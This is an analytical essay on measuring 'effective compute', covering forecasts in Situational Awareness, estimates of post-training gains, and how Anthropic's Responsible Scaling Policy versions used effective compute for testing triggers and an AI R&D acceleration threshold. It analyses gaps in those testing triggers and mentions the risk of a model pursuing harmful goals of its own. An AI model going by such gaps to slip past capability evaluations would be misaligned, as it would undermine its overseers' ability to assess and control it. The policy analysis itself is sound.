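Benchmark scores come from finished models, so they reflect post-training as well as pretraining, including some of what the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner counts separately as "unhobbling". The compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so when post-training raises a score, the model appears to have got more out of the same compute.

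If a short period includes a large one-off improvement, the rate of progress measured over it is unlikely to last. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are an example. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models on science and maths tests was equivalent to using roughly 10x as much training compute. Suppose pretraining methods improve 3x a year, or 9x over two years. If reasoning training adds a single 10x gain in that time, the total is 90x, or about 9.5x a year. Measured over only the year in which the gain arrived, the rate would be 30x.

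Some of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to answering. Scher uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting but doesn't count the compute used to answer. He compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it produced many more tokens per answer. Scher thinks running costs are usually too small to matter for catastrophic risks, while Shah thinks they matter for the tasks on which models are now economically useful.

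Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, affects the catch-up estimate most. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the original. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they knew of, though developers often don't say which models are distilled. Including them gave an estimate of about 5x a year instead of 6x, presumably because distilled models seldom set capability records. Scher's lines, by contrast, follow whichever model used the least compute, which tends to be a distilled one. He keeps distilled models because a developer who is catching up can use existing models.

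Differences in post-training can't explain the whole spread, because the studies also cover different years and all of them include better data. The newsletter article suggests an overall rate of about 10x a year with post-training included, and an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x. Its author finds even 10x hard to explain by algorithms alone, because it would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. He suspects most of the gain came from better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which tracks these gains, now lists data quality and training techniques alongside algorithms.

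The catch-up rate is the wrong rate for calculating the effective compute of a frontier run. Suppose a developer trains a record-breaking model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later a competitor matches that model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP by distilling it. Catch-up progress over that year is 20x. But the first developer can't use distillation to make its next 10^25 FLOP equivalent to 2 × 10^26, because there is no better model to distil.

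## Situational Awareness and the separate count of "unhobbling"

An estimate based on benchmark scores combines the gains from pretraining and post-training in one yearly rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, tried to count them separately in *Situational Awareness*, his book-length essay from June 2024. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he "counts the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) of effective compute and argues that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

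GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a few coherent sentences, and Aschenbrenner likens it to a preschooler. GPT-4, from 2023, beat most high-school students on their exams. Aschenbrenner works out how many OOMs separate the two models and asks when developers will have added about as many again. If each OOM brings a similar improvement, those additional OOMs should take models from the level of a smart high-school student to roughly that of an expert with a PhD.

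### Counting from GPT-2 to 2027

Aschenbrenner takes his physical compute figures from Epoch AI, which estimates about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He puts the total growth at 3,000 to 10,000x, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, although the lowest GPT-4 estimate implies 2,000x.

Aschenbrenner puts algorithmic progress at 0.5 OOMs a year, based on Epoch AI's studies of image classifiers and text prediction. Four years at that rate would be 2 OOMs. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI says it finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years of progress should count. He settles on 1 to 2 OOMs.

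| Period | Physical compute (OOMs) | Algorithms (OOMs) | Total (OOMs) | Unhobbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5–4 | 1–2 | 4.5–6 | from base model to chatbot |
| GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 3–6, best guess about 5 | from chatbot to agent |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading developer in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

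Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs, or 100,000x, is a little higher than his yearly rates suggest. At 0.5 OOMs a year each, compute and algorithms would together add 4 OOMs, or 10,000x, in four years. Reaching 5 requires either counting the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 or using the top of his range for compute. He describes the 100,000x as happening "over four years", which would be about 18x a year instead of 10x.

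Aschenbrenner doesn't expect this pace to last. He thinks that by the end of the decade training clusters will cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, about as much as anybody could afford, and chips will have little left to gain from being specialised for AI. He concludes that forecasters should spread their uncertainty about AGI over OOMs of effective compute, not over years. Since he expects developers to add around 10 OOMs this decade and far fewer in the next, he thinks AGI is most likely to come soon, and that if it doesn't, it may take much longer.

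The other weak point is data, since developers have already used much of the public internet. Aschenbrenner admits that models may become harder to improve even with more effective compute. In that case, an OOM would improve models less in 2027 than it did in 2021, and the second jump would be smaller than the first.

### What counts as unhobbling

Aschenbrenner distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. One produces a better base model, which is the model as it comes out of pretraining, and he counts this as algorithmic efficiency. The other, which he calls "unhobbling", gets more out of an existing base model. He compares the early use of language models to making someone answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Letting the model work through the problem in steps removes that handicap.

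| Example | What improved | Compute equivalent he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | Raters preferred a small model with RLHF to a much larger one without it | Over 100x, in model size |
| Chain of thought, or reasoning step by step | Maths and reasoning problems | Over 10x |
| Scaffolding, software that has models plan, draft and criticise in turn | GPT-3.5 with scaffolding beat plain GPT-4 on a coding test | None |
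| Tools such as a web browser | No measurement given | None |
| Longer context, the amount of text a model can take in at once | From 2,000 tokens to over a million | "Large", but no figure |
| Later post-training of GPT-4 | From about 50 to 72 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems | None |

He also cites a survey that found gains of 5 to 30x on many benchmarks.

Aschenbrenner's largest figure is for a gain that hadn't happened yet, from letting models reason for much longer. In 2024, models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be like months of work and would use 4 OOMs more compute to answer. Jones (2021) had found that in the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, Aschenbrenner writes, 4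 OOMs more thinking might be worth 3 OOMs of pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

That was a guess based on one board game, but he was right about the direction. Reasoning models have since given better answers by thinking for longer, although Epoch AI lists a gain of only roughly 10x, or 1 OOM, for the early ones.

### Two drivers or three?

Aschenbrenner is inconsistent about whether unhobbling belongs in effective compute. When he introduces compute, algorithms and unhobbling, he promises to "trace the scaleup for each in units of effective compute". But the caption to his main chart defines effective compute as physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, and adds that "unhobblings" are "not pictured". His totals also exclude unhobbling. Later he writes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as compute and algorithms, but that the gains are "at least on a roughly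 similar magnitude".

Readers have therefore reached different totals. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms, plus gains from unhobbling. Another reader, summarising *Situational Awareness*, attributed about 2 OOMs to unhobbling between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which would raise the total for that period to between 6.5 and 8 OOMs.

Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, describes three drivers of half an OOM each and says that together they add roughly one OOM a year, although they would add up to 1.5. Aschenbrenner gives no yearly rate for unhobbling in the text of the chapter, and the one OOM is the sum of the other two drivers, compute and algorithmic efficiency.

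One order of magnitude (OOM) a year is 10x annual growth, which compounds to 10,000x over four years. At 1.5 OOMs a year, growth is about 32x annually and 1,000,000x over the same period.

### A compute scale for gains after pretraining

Counting unhobbling as one of three drivers requires a number for it. Six months before the essay, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate such numbers for individual techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their study is probably the survey behind Aschenbrenner's 5 to 30x. It covers five kinds of "post-training enhancement": tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

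"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) expresses each technique's compute-equivalent gain as C′/C. C is the training compute of the enhanced model, and C′ is the training compute a model of the same family would need to match its score without the enhancement.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, though it took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. On those questions, the tools were therefore worth at least a 20x increase in training compute, although the two models also differ in other ways, which makes the ratio less reliable.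 The tools included a translator but did not significantly improve performance on translation.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20x on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9x on several tests | None | Up to 10x |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26x on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200x |
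| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human examples, then RLHF) | Over 3,900x at following instructions, over 130x on three benchmarks, none on many others | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques gave more than 5x and some more than 20x, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

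A high ratio can also mean that extra training compute does little for the task. Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, is an extreme example. When it also used majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer, its calculated gain was 1.2 million on MATH but only 6 on an easier set of maths problems. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high.

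InstructGPT's 3,900x is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training was meant to increase. Aschenbrenner's figure of over 100x for RLHF comes from the same research and is also based on people's preferences, so it doesn't measure a general gain in ability.

The estimated gain from chain of thought is probably also too high. The estimate compares PaLM models of different sizes, and Google trained the largest one on too little data for its size. If that model had been trained on enough data, scaling up would have helped more and the estimated gain would have been smaller. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with more recent models.

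### Multiplying the gains

If the gains were independent, they would multiply, and five techniques worth 10x each would give 100,000x, as much as Aschenbrenner expects from compute and algorithms together by 2027. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower than the product, because techniques that help with the same task have diminishing returns. They couldn't test this properly because few papers report results for techniques both separately and together.

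The best available data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, though three of the six techniques lowered the score slightly. A model with less than a third as many parameters and all six techniques did a little better than the larger model with none, so the six together were equivalent to about 6x more training compute.

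InstructGPT's 3,900x is itself the product of 30x for fine-tuning on human examples and 130x for RLHF. Multiplying is easier to justify here because OpenAI measured the RLHF gain on models that had already been fine-tuned. It isn't justified in the same way when each gain is measured separately against a plain model.

### Delisle's check of the numbers

Delisle compared the essay's forecasts with public data up to June 2025 and concluded that they mostly held up. Investment, chip production and electricity use were on track, while the largest training clusters and AI revenue were behind. The evidence on effective compute is weaker than his overall conclusion suggests.

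For physical compute, he drew a line that starts at GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and rises by half an OOM a year. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above the line. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an OOM below it, which put them up to a year behind. But most of the FLOP figures are rough guesses.

For algorithms, Delisle multiplied cautious estimates of 1.5x for better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), 2x for mixture-of-experts models and 1.2x for better data, and got about 3.5x. The most optimistic published figures gave 10x. Over 15 months, these gains amount to 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, in line with Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

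However, June 2025 was 27 months after GPT-4's release, and over that period the same factors give only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. One commenter also doubted the optimiser figure, because developers adopt few of the many new optimisers said to bring large savings. Delisle allowed a range of 0.2 to 0.8 because he didn't know how much the gains overlapped. His list covers only published methods, so the true rate could still be 0.5 or higher, but his evidence doesn't confirm that.

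For unhobbling, Delisle estimated 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and called the method unrigorous. One problem is that he relied partly on ratios of scores. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, which Delisle described as a 4.5x jump. That is 4.5 times as many correct answers, which could be worth much more or much less than 4.5 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues studied a case in which better feedback raised a maths score from 52 to about 60 percent, a factor of only 1.15. They calculated that achieving the same gain by scaling up training would have taken about 8 times as much training compute.

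*Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) still relies on his audit for the OOM calculations. It grades eight of the essay's predictions: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

### Does "OOM" keep changing its meaning?

One critic of the essay calls the OOM, or order of magnitude, a made-up unit because Aschenbrenner leaves unclear what quantity he is measuring with it. Sometimes he means FLOP, sometimes better algorithms and unhobbling, and sometimes, the critic argues, the abilities of the models themselves. Putting these on one logarithmic scale makes it look as if somebody had measured steady exponential growth in their total.

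A commenter replied that each driver has a clear enough definition in terms of training FLOP, even if the compute equivalent of unhobbling is hard to estimate. The critic accepted that unhobbling improves models, but saw no reason to think it would keep improving them exponentially.

The commenter is right about the definitions, and the main chart's axis has a definite meaning because it excludes unhobbling. The critic's point about abilities is harder to answer, because the change from preschooler to high-school student took both 4.5 to 6 OOMs and a round of unhobbling, from base model to chatbot. Another 5 OOMs alone might not produce an equal jump. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this when he writes that unhobbling may fall short of his hopes and leave us with "expert chatbots" instead of expert coworkers.

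### Why it makes sense to keep unhobbling separate

The best reason to count unhobbling separately is that no single compute multiplier describes its effect. Davidson and colleagues found that the same technique could help as much as thousands of times more compute on one test and not at all on another. More pretraining usually helps across a wide range of tasks, so one multiplier describes it reasonably well. To include unhobbling in the total, a forecaster would first have to choose the tasks, and the total would depend heavily on that choice.

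For agents, the ratio may not exist. If a model can browse the web, run code and store notes only with scaffolding, no amount of extra training would let the bare model do the same task, so C′ has no value and the ratio is undefined. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the scaffolding techniques. The change from chatbot to agent, which Aschenbrenner cares about most, is of this kind.

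A yearly rate would also suggest steadier progress than the evidence supports. Davidson and colleagues thought majority voting and picking the best of several answers might be one-time gains, though they expected better tools, prompts and agents to keep coming. Aschenbrenner describes unhobblings as "likely finite".

Keeping unhobbling separate from algorithmic efficiency also helps to avoid double counting. Aschenbrenner can add unhobbling separately because his rate for algorithms mostly leaves it out. A forecaster who added it to a benchmark-based rate would count some gains twice, because that rate already includes some unhobbling.

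Algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling still overlap in places. To illustrate algorithmic efficiency, Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of getting half the MATH problems right fell by nearly 1,000x in under two years. He attributes about 20x of this to the step from Minerva to GPT-4, mainly because Minerva had to answer each problem 64 times and take a majority vote. Davidson and colleagues count majority voting as a post-training enhancement, so his example of algorithmic efficiency depends partly on unhobbling. He also lists longer context under unhobbling, but describes it as "effectively a large compute efficiency gain".

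A count that excludes unhobbling can also miss most of the improvement that users notice. METR tested systems built on the same GPT-4 base model, and therefore with the same base effective compute, on a set of agent tasks. The base model completed 5 percent of them, the version OpenAI first released completed 20 percent, and later versions with better post-training, tools and scaffolding completed nearly 40 percent.

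## Effective compute in the safety policies of AI developers

An AI company that tests its models for dangerous abilities has to decide when to repeat the tests. Effective compute can guide that decision but can't be the only guide, because METR found that later versions of GPT-4 completed far more tasks than earlier ones with the same base model. From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic used both effective compute and elapsed time to schedule tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. It tested again after a fixed increase in effective compute, and also after a fixed number of months to catch gains from better post-training and tools. Version 2 of the policy also used effective compute to define how fast AI progress would have to become before the company needed much stronger security.

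Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy that September. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security and limits on use at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. A footnote defined "scaling" as making AI systems more capable through either more compute or better algorithms. A limit on physical compute would therefore have missed gains from better algorithms, which the policy was also meant to cover.

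### Testing after every fourfold increase

Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would test a model for the dangerous abilities of the next safety level after every 4x jump in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train "if no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques are included". A new run with twice the FLOP of the last tested model and methods twice as efficient would therefore count as a 4x jump and need testing.

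The definition mentions fine-tuning, but the suggested measurement mostly leaves it out. Anthropic planned to track how capabilities scaled, for instance by measuring the model's prediction error on a test set. As in the studies of text prediction, this measure misses changes that make a model much more useful without lowering its prediction error, and Anthropic included the three-month rule to cover such cases.

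Anthropic chose to test at every 4x increase in effective compute so that its tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, meaning that if a model first failed the warning test at an effective compute of W, the danger should start no earlier than 6W. In the worst case, a model just below W would pass and the next test would come just below 4W, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the danger point.

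This margin was meant to let training continue during the tests. If a company used the same chips for 90 days and reached 6W on the last day, it would pass W on day 15 and 4W on day 60, leaving 30 days to finish the tests and stop.

The buffer was the weak point, because knowing that a test gives a warning 6x early requires knowing how the tested ability grows with effective compute. The test for autonomous abilities consisted of tasks that would take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks set off the warning. Anthropic chose half as a cautious level that would provide the buffer, but gave no calculation linking it to a factor of 6.

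A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

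Version 1.0 also defined how much effort should go into bringing out a model's abilities. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it was already dangerous or could become so with post-training that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied three months later fell below that threshold. But fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations gave a gain of about 10x and cost 2.5 percent, which an attacker with a stolen model could presumably also afford.

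### What changed in version 2

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the 4x interval but dropped the 6x buffer and the 1 percent rule, and extended the calendar interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the three-month interval had led teams to run tests often rather than improve them.

By version 2.1 the rule worked in two stages. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. If it wasn't, no further testing was necessary, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order it. A model counted as notably more capable if either of these was true:

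- it performed better on automated tests in risky domains by an amount worth 4x or more in effective compute
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated

An increase of K in effective compute now meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks by an amount "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Post-training was now clearly outside the measure. Anthropic said it used calendar time for post-training gains because it didn't yet have a metric for them, and it linked to the study by Davidson and colleagues for examples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the rule and the definition.

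This use of effective compute is more modest than in most forecasts. Anthropic resets the baseline after each round of thorough testing, so it only had to extend the older model's scaling curve by a factor of 4. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curve for LSTMs by about five orders of magnitude. Even if better methods help more at larger scales, the error over a factor of 4 should usually be small.

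The slope of the curve still matters. If prediction error falls as compute to the power −0.05, a 4x increase in compute cuts the error by 6.7 percent. Suppose the company measures that improvement but isn't sure of the exponent. If the exponent were −0.06, the improvement would correspond to only a 3.2x increase in compute, and the company wouldn't need to test. If it were −0.04, the improvement would correspond to a 5.7x increase, and the tests would be overdue.

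Combining several domains can also hide a large gain in one of them. If a new model improved by the equivalent of 30x in one of four equally weighted domains and 1.5x in each of the others, the geometric average would be 3.2x. The model wouldn't reach the trigger, even if the 30x gain was in biology. The policy officer's discretion offers some protection, as long as somebody looks at the domains separately.

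Anthropic also used the measure to decide when to stop training. It promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company couldn't provide it or an adequate substitute, it would not train other models of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". If the restricted model had used 10^25 FLOP, a new run with methods 2.5 times as efficient would have to stop before reaching 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the policy officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x increase in effective compute until the safeguards were ready.

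### How often the trigger fires

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the average time between tests at an interval of K is

months between tests = 12 × log(K) ÷ log(g)

The table gives the result for three rates of growth. The middle rate, 11.8x, is Anthropic's estimate of past growth without post-training, and 1,000x is its estimate of growth in a dangerously fast year.

| Interval | At 10x a year | At 11.8x a year | At 1,000x a year |
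|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.6 months | 3.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 4x | 7.2 months | 6.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 6x | 9.3 months | 8.7 months | 3.1 months |

Anthropic required testing after a 4x increase in effective compute, and in version 1.0 of its policy it suggested that more dangerous models might need testing every 2x. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly chose 2x and 6x, respectively, for similar triggers in their first safety frameworks.

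At normal rates of growth, the three-month rule in version 1.0 would require testing long before effective compute had increased 4x, which fits Anthropic's complaint that it was testing too often. Under version 2, the six-month rule would apply only slightly before a 4x increase, which would take 6.7 months. These are averages, however, and companies train large models one at a time, so a single new model can be a jump of well over 4x.

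The 4x rule would matter more if progress sped up. If effective compute grew 1,000x a year, it would grow about 32x between tests at a company that tested only every six months. A rule based on effective compute automatically requires more frequent tests as progress accelerates. With a fixed schedule, somebody would have to notice the acceleration and shorten the interval.

Because the two triggers are separate, gains that fall short of each one can also combine into a large increase. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training was equivalent to 3x a year, or about 1.6x over five months. A new model with 3x the effective compute and five months of better post-training would therefore be ahead by a factor of 4.7 without meeting either trigger. In the worst case, a model with just under 4x the effective compute and just under six months of better post-training would be ahead by a factor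 of 6.9.

For the three-month rule in version 1.0, the same calculation gives at most 5.3x, which is within that version's 6x buffer. By this estimate, the six-month rule allows more than the old buffer would have covered. Testing did not necessarily become less safe overall, because Anthropic also asked for more thorough tests and for forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round. But the forecasts were informal, and the policy no longer set a numerical margin.

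### Could an outsider check?

People outside the company could not have checked the 4x trigger from public information. Under the version 2 definition, they would have needed more than the new model's FLOP, which matters less than the baseline model's scaling curve, the datasets and their weights, and the new model's scores before post-training. The policy contains none of those three, and public benchmark scores nearly always come from models that have already been through post-training.

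Estimating the increase in effective compute from FLOP and published efficiency rates would give too wide a range to be much help. Epoch AI's interval for yearly efficiency gains in text prediction runs from 1.5x to 64x, so a company that trained its new model a year after the last one with twice the FLOP could have an increase of 3x to 128x. Anthropic also called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and wrote that it might replace the metric with something similar.

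Dates are much easier to check than effective compute. In the October 2024 entry, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Reporting an overrun in effective compute that precisely would first require agreement on how to measure it.

Under version 2.1, Anthropic promised to share summaries of its reports on each model's capabilities with staff and fuller versions with a smaller group, so some people inside the company could have looked at the evidence. It also promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure but wasn't meant to judge the results.

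### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's second use of the term concerned when AI might make AI research dangerously fast. Anthropic had added a threshold for this in October 2024, and version 2.1 of its policy split the threshold into two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

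A model at AI R&D-5 would need at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing it. Anthropic would also have to argue in detail either that the model wasn't pursuing harmful goals of its own or that the company had reduced that risk to an acceptable level.

It made "dramatic acceleration" precise by comparing it with the past. The threshold would be met if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model rose in one year, or looked set to rise, by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average from three factors:

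| Source of growth | One average year | Two average years |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 4.2x | 17.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| Post-training | 3x | 9x |
| All three | 35x | about 1,240x |
| Without post-training | 11.8x | 138x |

At Anthropic's estimated growth rate of 35x a year, effective compute grows 1,225x (35 × 35) in two years. Anthropic rounded this down to about 1,000x, which takes 1.94 years at that rate.

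The first two figures come from Epoch AI. Anthropic called the 3x for post-training an "informal estimate", and the 1,000x depends on it heavily. The threshold covers two years, so any error in a yearly rate is squared. With 2x for post-training instead of 3x, the threshold would be about 550x, and with 5x it would be about 3,500x. The 2.8x for algorithms is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues gave an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x a year in 2024, which would put the threshold between about 500x and 6,300x.

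That would matter less if Anthropic measured the year being tested in the same way as the earlier ones, since the test is whether progress has doubled in speed. If the method overstated the speed of progress in both periods by the same proportion in OOMs, the comparison would still hold. The errors would no longer cancel if Anthropic treated 1,000x as a fixed target and measured the later year differently.

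Version 2.1 used two different measures of effective compute. The 4x trigger was based on pretrained models, while the 1,000x danger threshold included post-training. Someone who applied the trigger's definition to the danger threshold would wait for pretraining alone to improve 1,000x in a year. That is 2.8 years of progress at the normal rate of 11.8x a year, so they would recognize the danger much too late. Without post-training, the correct threshold would be 138x.

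The opposite mistake would be to use the 138x threshold but include post-training in the measured growth. An assessor who did this would find the threshold reached too early, after a year of growth at only 1.4 times the normal pace.

Even with consistent definitions, AI research would have to more than double in speed to reach the threshold. Better research can't quickly produce more chips or money. If physical compute still grew at 4.2x a year, algorithms and post-training together would have to improve about 240x in one year to reach 1,000x, which is roughly 2.6 years of progress at their normal rate of 8.4x a year.

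However, although the threshold's heading referred to an ability to cause acceleration, the specific test was an observed or projected increase in effective compute, whatever the cause. An enormous spending boom could have met it without any help from AI. The test also referred to the world's most capable model, so Anthropic might have had to estimate the training compute and post-training of a competitor's system, which is much harder than measuring its own.

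In practice, Anthropic first tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. If the model couldn't, the company considered that enough to show it was below both research thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and didn't need to calculate a growth rate.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the lower threshold. But it wrote that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

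### Progress without a unit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the 4x trigger and mentions effective compute only in its record of earlier changes. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also explain how the model changes the analysis, usually in the system card, the technical document published with a model. It has 30 days to publish such an explanation for certain models that it uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

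At 10x a year, effective compute grows by 1.8x in three months and 3.2x in six, so on average the new schedule is more frequent than once per 4x increase. The rule about significantly more capable models should also help if progress speeds up. But Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", whereas "4x or more" was at least a specific number.

Anthropic kept the danger threshold but shortened it. The threshold would apply once the company decided that a model could produce, in one year, two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace. This is the same comparison as in AI R&D-5, but without the 35x and 1,000x figures or the list of what counts as progress.

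Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic would do if the threshold was met. In 2025 the company had promised at least ASL-4 security. Now it promised a list of its own measures, such as security research and detailed logs of its AI development. It recommended stronger protection against the best-resourced attackers for the whole industry, but said it could not commit to following that recommendation alone. It would delay development to make a strong safety case if it had clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors. It would match its competitors' safety measures if it had strong evidence that all relevant competitors had adequate protection.

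Readers soon found the new wording ambiguous, because it could mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. Anthropic announced in April that it was referring to capabilities. In an example from a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow 3x a year, so normal progress is a 9x "effective scaleup" a year, and double that rate would be something like 81x.

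In the same example, the two readings require very different algorithmic gains. If AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, they would improve 9x a year instead of 3x. With compute still growing 3x a year, the total gain would be 27x, and overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before. Doubling overall progress, to 81x a year, would require algorithms to improve 27x in a year, which normally takes three years.

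Doubling researchers' productivity would probably have an even smaller effect. Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. AI Futures Project missed this distinction in its early timelines model.

### Twice as fast as what?

Version 3.1 set out two ways to meet the threshold. One doesn't depend on a growth rate at all. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two conditions:

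- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI
- automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute, so that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration

Anthropic described the changes to the policy as mostly clarifications, though it said that this one involved some changes of substance. The largest was to the baseline, which went from the pace of AI progress in 2018 to 2024 to how fast AI would be improving today if AI weren't helping. People can at least try to measure the earlier pace, but nobody can observe the new baseline, just as Hernandez and Brown could not observe what an elite team of 2012 would have done with a very large amount of compute.

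Under the new baseline, AI can also count as doubling the rate of progress even when progress is no faster than the year before. If a chip shortage would have slowed progress from 9x a year to 3x without help from AI, but AI tools keep it at 9x, then progress is twice as fast as it would have been, because a 9x gain equals two successive 3x gains.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, automation that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere does not meet the threshold. Progress now has to be twice as fast as it would be without AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over an extended period, at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Anthropic reasoned that automation that only offsets a slowdown would most likely continue the existing trend, whereas the threshold is meant to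 catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself. It also changed "could lead to even greater acceleration" to "seems likely to".

The versions give different answers for four hypothetical years. The table uses 9x, from Anthropic's example, as both the average and the fastest past rate. Any difference between the second and third columns is assumed to come from automation.

| What happens | Growth without AI's help | Actual growth | Version 2.1 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
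|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over much of the research | 9x | 81x | Met | Met | Met |
| AI makes up for a chip shortage | 3x | 9x | Not met | Arguably met | Not met |
| AI more than makes up for it | 3x | 27x | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Spending rises enormously | 81x | 81x | Met | Not met | Not met |

The third row is the most debatable. In it, AI has tripled the rate of progress, measured in orders of magnitude, and the overall pace is 1.5 times the previous record. That looks like an early stage of what Anthropic wants to detect, but the threshold is not met until growth reaches 81x. The other condition would apply if the models could already replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost, but neither condition would apply if they could do most of the work and not all of it.

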